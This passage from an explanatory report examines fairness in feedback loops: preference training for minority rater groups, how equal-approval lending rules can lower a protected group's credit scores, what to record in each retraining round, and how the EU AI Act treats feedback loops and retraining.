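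| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped at every minority share in the film-review task, but only up to 10% in mathematics. With the true preferences instead of learned ones, training reached 0.808 and 0.415, so a sizeable shortfall remained. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority share than with 1%. More data shouldn't make results worse, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

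The researchers simulated the groups and gave them something in common. Both film-review groups liked short answers, and both mathematics groups valued correct ones. Shared traits should help most in this situation. Real groups may have less in common, or the developer may not know which rater belongs to which group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that even finding the single model with the best average across groups may require that information, which is often missing.

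Developers can try to infer the groups from raters' comparisons and train a separate reward model for each. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues did this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), using 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model for all raters predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

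This is weak evidence about minorities. The paper calls one of its three groups the majority, but each group had 20 raters. The single model was also easy to beat because it did worse than random guessing, and nobody trained a chatbot on the new scores.

Researchers who use a method that serves groups separately should also report how much each group gains. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), equal amounts of training produced unequal gains across groups. The training data treated each group's most popular survey answer as correct and rejected all the others, including answers that a large part of the group had chosen. Splitting raters by group can therefore still exclude minority views within each group.

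The reference model also matters, because the KL penalty pulls every new model towards it. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate reference models for majority and minority users for this reason. If developers repeat preference training, the easiest precaution may be to restart each round from the original model, which mostly stopped the growth of traits in Roe and colleagues' experiment. The experiments by Mukherjee's and Gopinadh's teams covered a single round, so they don't show whether group-specific rewards would prevent that growth. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a "jury" of personalised reward models that changes over time, which at least allows preferences to be updated.

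### When equal approval rates backfire

Another approach is to apply a fairness rule to the decisions, such as requiring a bank to approve the same percentage of applicants from each group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a rule can lower the credit scores of the group it is meant to protect. Lower scores would then count against the group's members the next time they apply.

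In the paper's model, a person's credit score determines *p*, the chance that the person repays a loan. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it:

bank's expected profit = *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss

expected change in score = *p* × rise − (1 − *p*) × fall

Suppose the bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It breaks even when the probability of repayment, *p*, is 80%. If repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default removes 150, the borrower breaks even at 66.7%. Between 66.7% and 80%, a loan costs the bank a little but helps the borrower on average. Below 66.7%, it tends to hurt both.

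Suppose a bank lends to two groups. Of every 100 people in group A, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 50% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. In group B, 80 have a 90% chance and 20 have a 50% chance. Without any constraint, the bank lends to 20% of A and 80% of B. If it must approve both groups at the same rate, the most profitable rate depends on A's size.

| Rule | A's share of applicants | Approval rate for A | Average change in A's scores |
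|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal rates | Under 16.7% | 80% | −5.3 |
| Equal rates | 16.7% to 25% | 70% | +3.0 |
| Equal rates | 25% to 66.7% | 40% | +14.3 |

The rule does the most harm to the smallest groups. When A is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to A than by refusing good customers in B. As A grows, those bad loans become too expensive, and the bank settles on a lower rate that happens to suit A's members better.

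Liu and colleagues prove this more generally. Equal approval rates lower a group's average score if the group is a small enough part of the population and if lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its scores. They also assume, as in the example, that banks are more cautious than borrowers' interests require. On that assumption, a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may pass up many loans that would have raised it.

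A different rule requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. In the example, it would approve about 77% of a very small group A and lower its average by 2.6 points, which is still harmful, but less so. In other cases it approves fewer people than the bank would have without any rule. Liu and colleagues found situations where each rule helps while the other harms, so neither is the safe choice in general.

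The conclusion changes if the bank's estimates are biased. Suppose the 30 people in A whom the bank rates at 50% would repay 80% of the time. Approving 80% of A would then raise its average score by 15 points, more than the 10.5 it gains without a rule. Such underestimates widen the range of cases in which fairness rules help. A regulator therefore needs to know why approval rates differ before deciding to equalise them.

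The paper's alternative is to maximise the disadvantaged group's improvement while limiting the bank's lost profit. In the example with accurate estimates, this means lending to 40% of A, which would cost the bank 5 units per 100 members, half of what it earns from them without a rule. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related method that searches for the most accurate model that keeps later effects within set limits. Both approaches require good forecasts of how decisions change people's lives. Liu and colleagues' simulations with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, but the effects of loans on scores were assumed. The model also treats a refusal as harmless and covers only one round.

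A fairer policy can also be better for the bank. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies on the population each policy would create, instead of on old data. In the example above, a loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying earns the bank nothing today, but it raises that person's score by 30 points on average, which makes the next loan more profitable.

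Valdrighi and colleagues prove that effects like this can outweigh the initial cost when the policy aims to help the worst-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. If the policy instead aims to equalise the groups, this also requires the bank to gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other. In tests on credit-score data where only approved loans affected the bank's costs, when a policy gave fairness a small weight, some policy that gave it more was better for one side and no worse for the other.

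Their results show that accuracy can be a misleading measure for the bank. It can improve because borrowers' finances got worse, since people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify.

### What to record in every round

A single audit can't show whether a problem is growing, and even two may be too few. Suppose a test includes 900 questions from one group, and the system answers 70% of them correctly. The margin of error is about 3 points, or 4.2 for the difference between two versions tested on separate sets of questions. If accuracy for the group falls by 1 point per round, the change between consecutive versions is too small to distinguish from chance, but after five rounds the total fall of 5 points exceeds the margin.

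The comparison must also use a fixed reference, such as the human-labelled test set that would have exposed the drift in Wyllie and colleagues' chains. Because languages change and test questions leak into training data, developers should add new questions over time and keep reporting results on the old ones.

Accuracy alone won't locate the cause. A useful record would cover each route by which one round affects the next:

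| Record in every round | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of each group's text that each filter keeps | A filter that is becoming harsher towards a group |
| Amounts of new human data, old human data, users' chats and model output, with group shares | A return route that carries more of the data |
| Scores for matched answers in different dialects, and who the raters are | Drift in the reward model or the rater pool |
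| Each group's errors on the fixed test, with the number of questions | A gap that is growing |
| Who joins, leaves, changes language or opts out of training | A sampling loop |
| Outcomes for a few people accepted at random | Errors about people the system normally rejects |

These records can show that a gap and a possible cause changed together. To measure the loop's contribution, a developer would have to train a second model without the data that the loop feeds back. A small model may be enough for a first estimate, though its biases may not match those of the full model.

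The hardest problem to avoid is needing to know who belongs to which group. Asking about ethnicity or disability intrudes on users' privacy, and guessing produces errors like those in the AAL labels. A panel of volunteers who agree to be tested with each new version would need far less personal data, although it would miss people who had already given up on the product.

### What EU law will require

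Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service. Providers must design these systems so that biased outputs don't feed into later inputs, or do so as little as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. This wording comes from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the 2026 amendments.

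The rule does not yet apply to any system. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The firm lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the Annex III areas, and *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) confirms that they also include credit scoring of individuals.

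Many of the hiring, lending and policing loops described earlier could therefore fall under Article 15(4) if they occurred in the EU. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it learns from its users, but a system for ranking job applicants that was built on one would be.

It is less clear whether periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn under Article 15(4). The wording most obviously fits a system that updates itself while people use it. A developer who retrains a hiring program every six months could argue that each released version stays fixed and so doesn't learn after release. *Update Opacity* (2026) reads the Act more broadly and groups periodic retraining within preset limits with online learning. That reading suits the rule's purpose better, since biased decisions can return as training data in both cases.

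Article 10 is clearer about the data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and to take measures against it, whether or not the system keeps learning. In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, the Act also lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which would make some of the group measurements above easier.

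Retraining can also trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before release. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), this happens when a change was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that a provider can therefore avoid a fresh assessment by describing planned retraining in advance. The paper compares this with American rules for medical devices, under which the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes and the criteria each new version must meet.

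The plan's effect then depends largely on what it measures. A plan that requires only 93% average accuracy would allow the release in the earlier benchmark example, where the average rose while a small group's score fell by ten points. A plan could instead set a minimum score for each group and limit how far the gap may grow between versions. Other articles require continuous risk management, event logs and, "when appropriate", information about performance for specific groups. None expressly requires providers to compare each group's results from one version to the next.

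Official guidance could fill that gap. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). European Parliament Research counted one published technical standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. That standard covers quality management, and the others were still in development.
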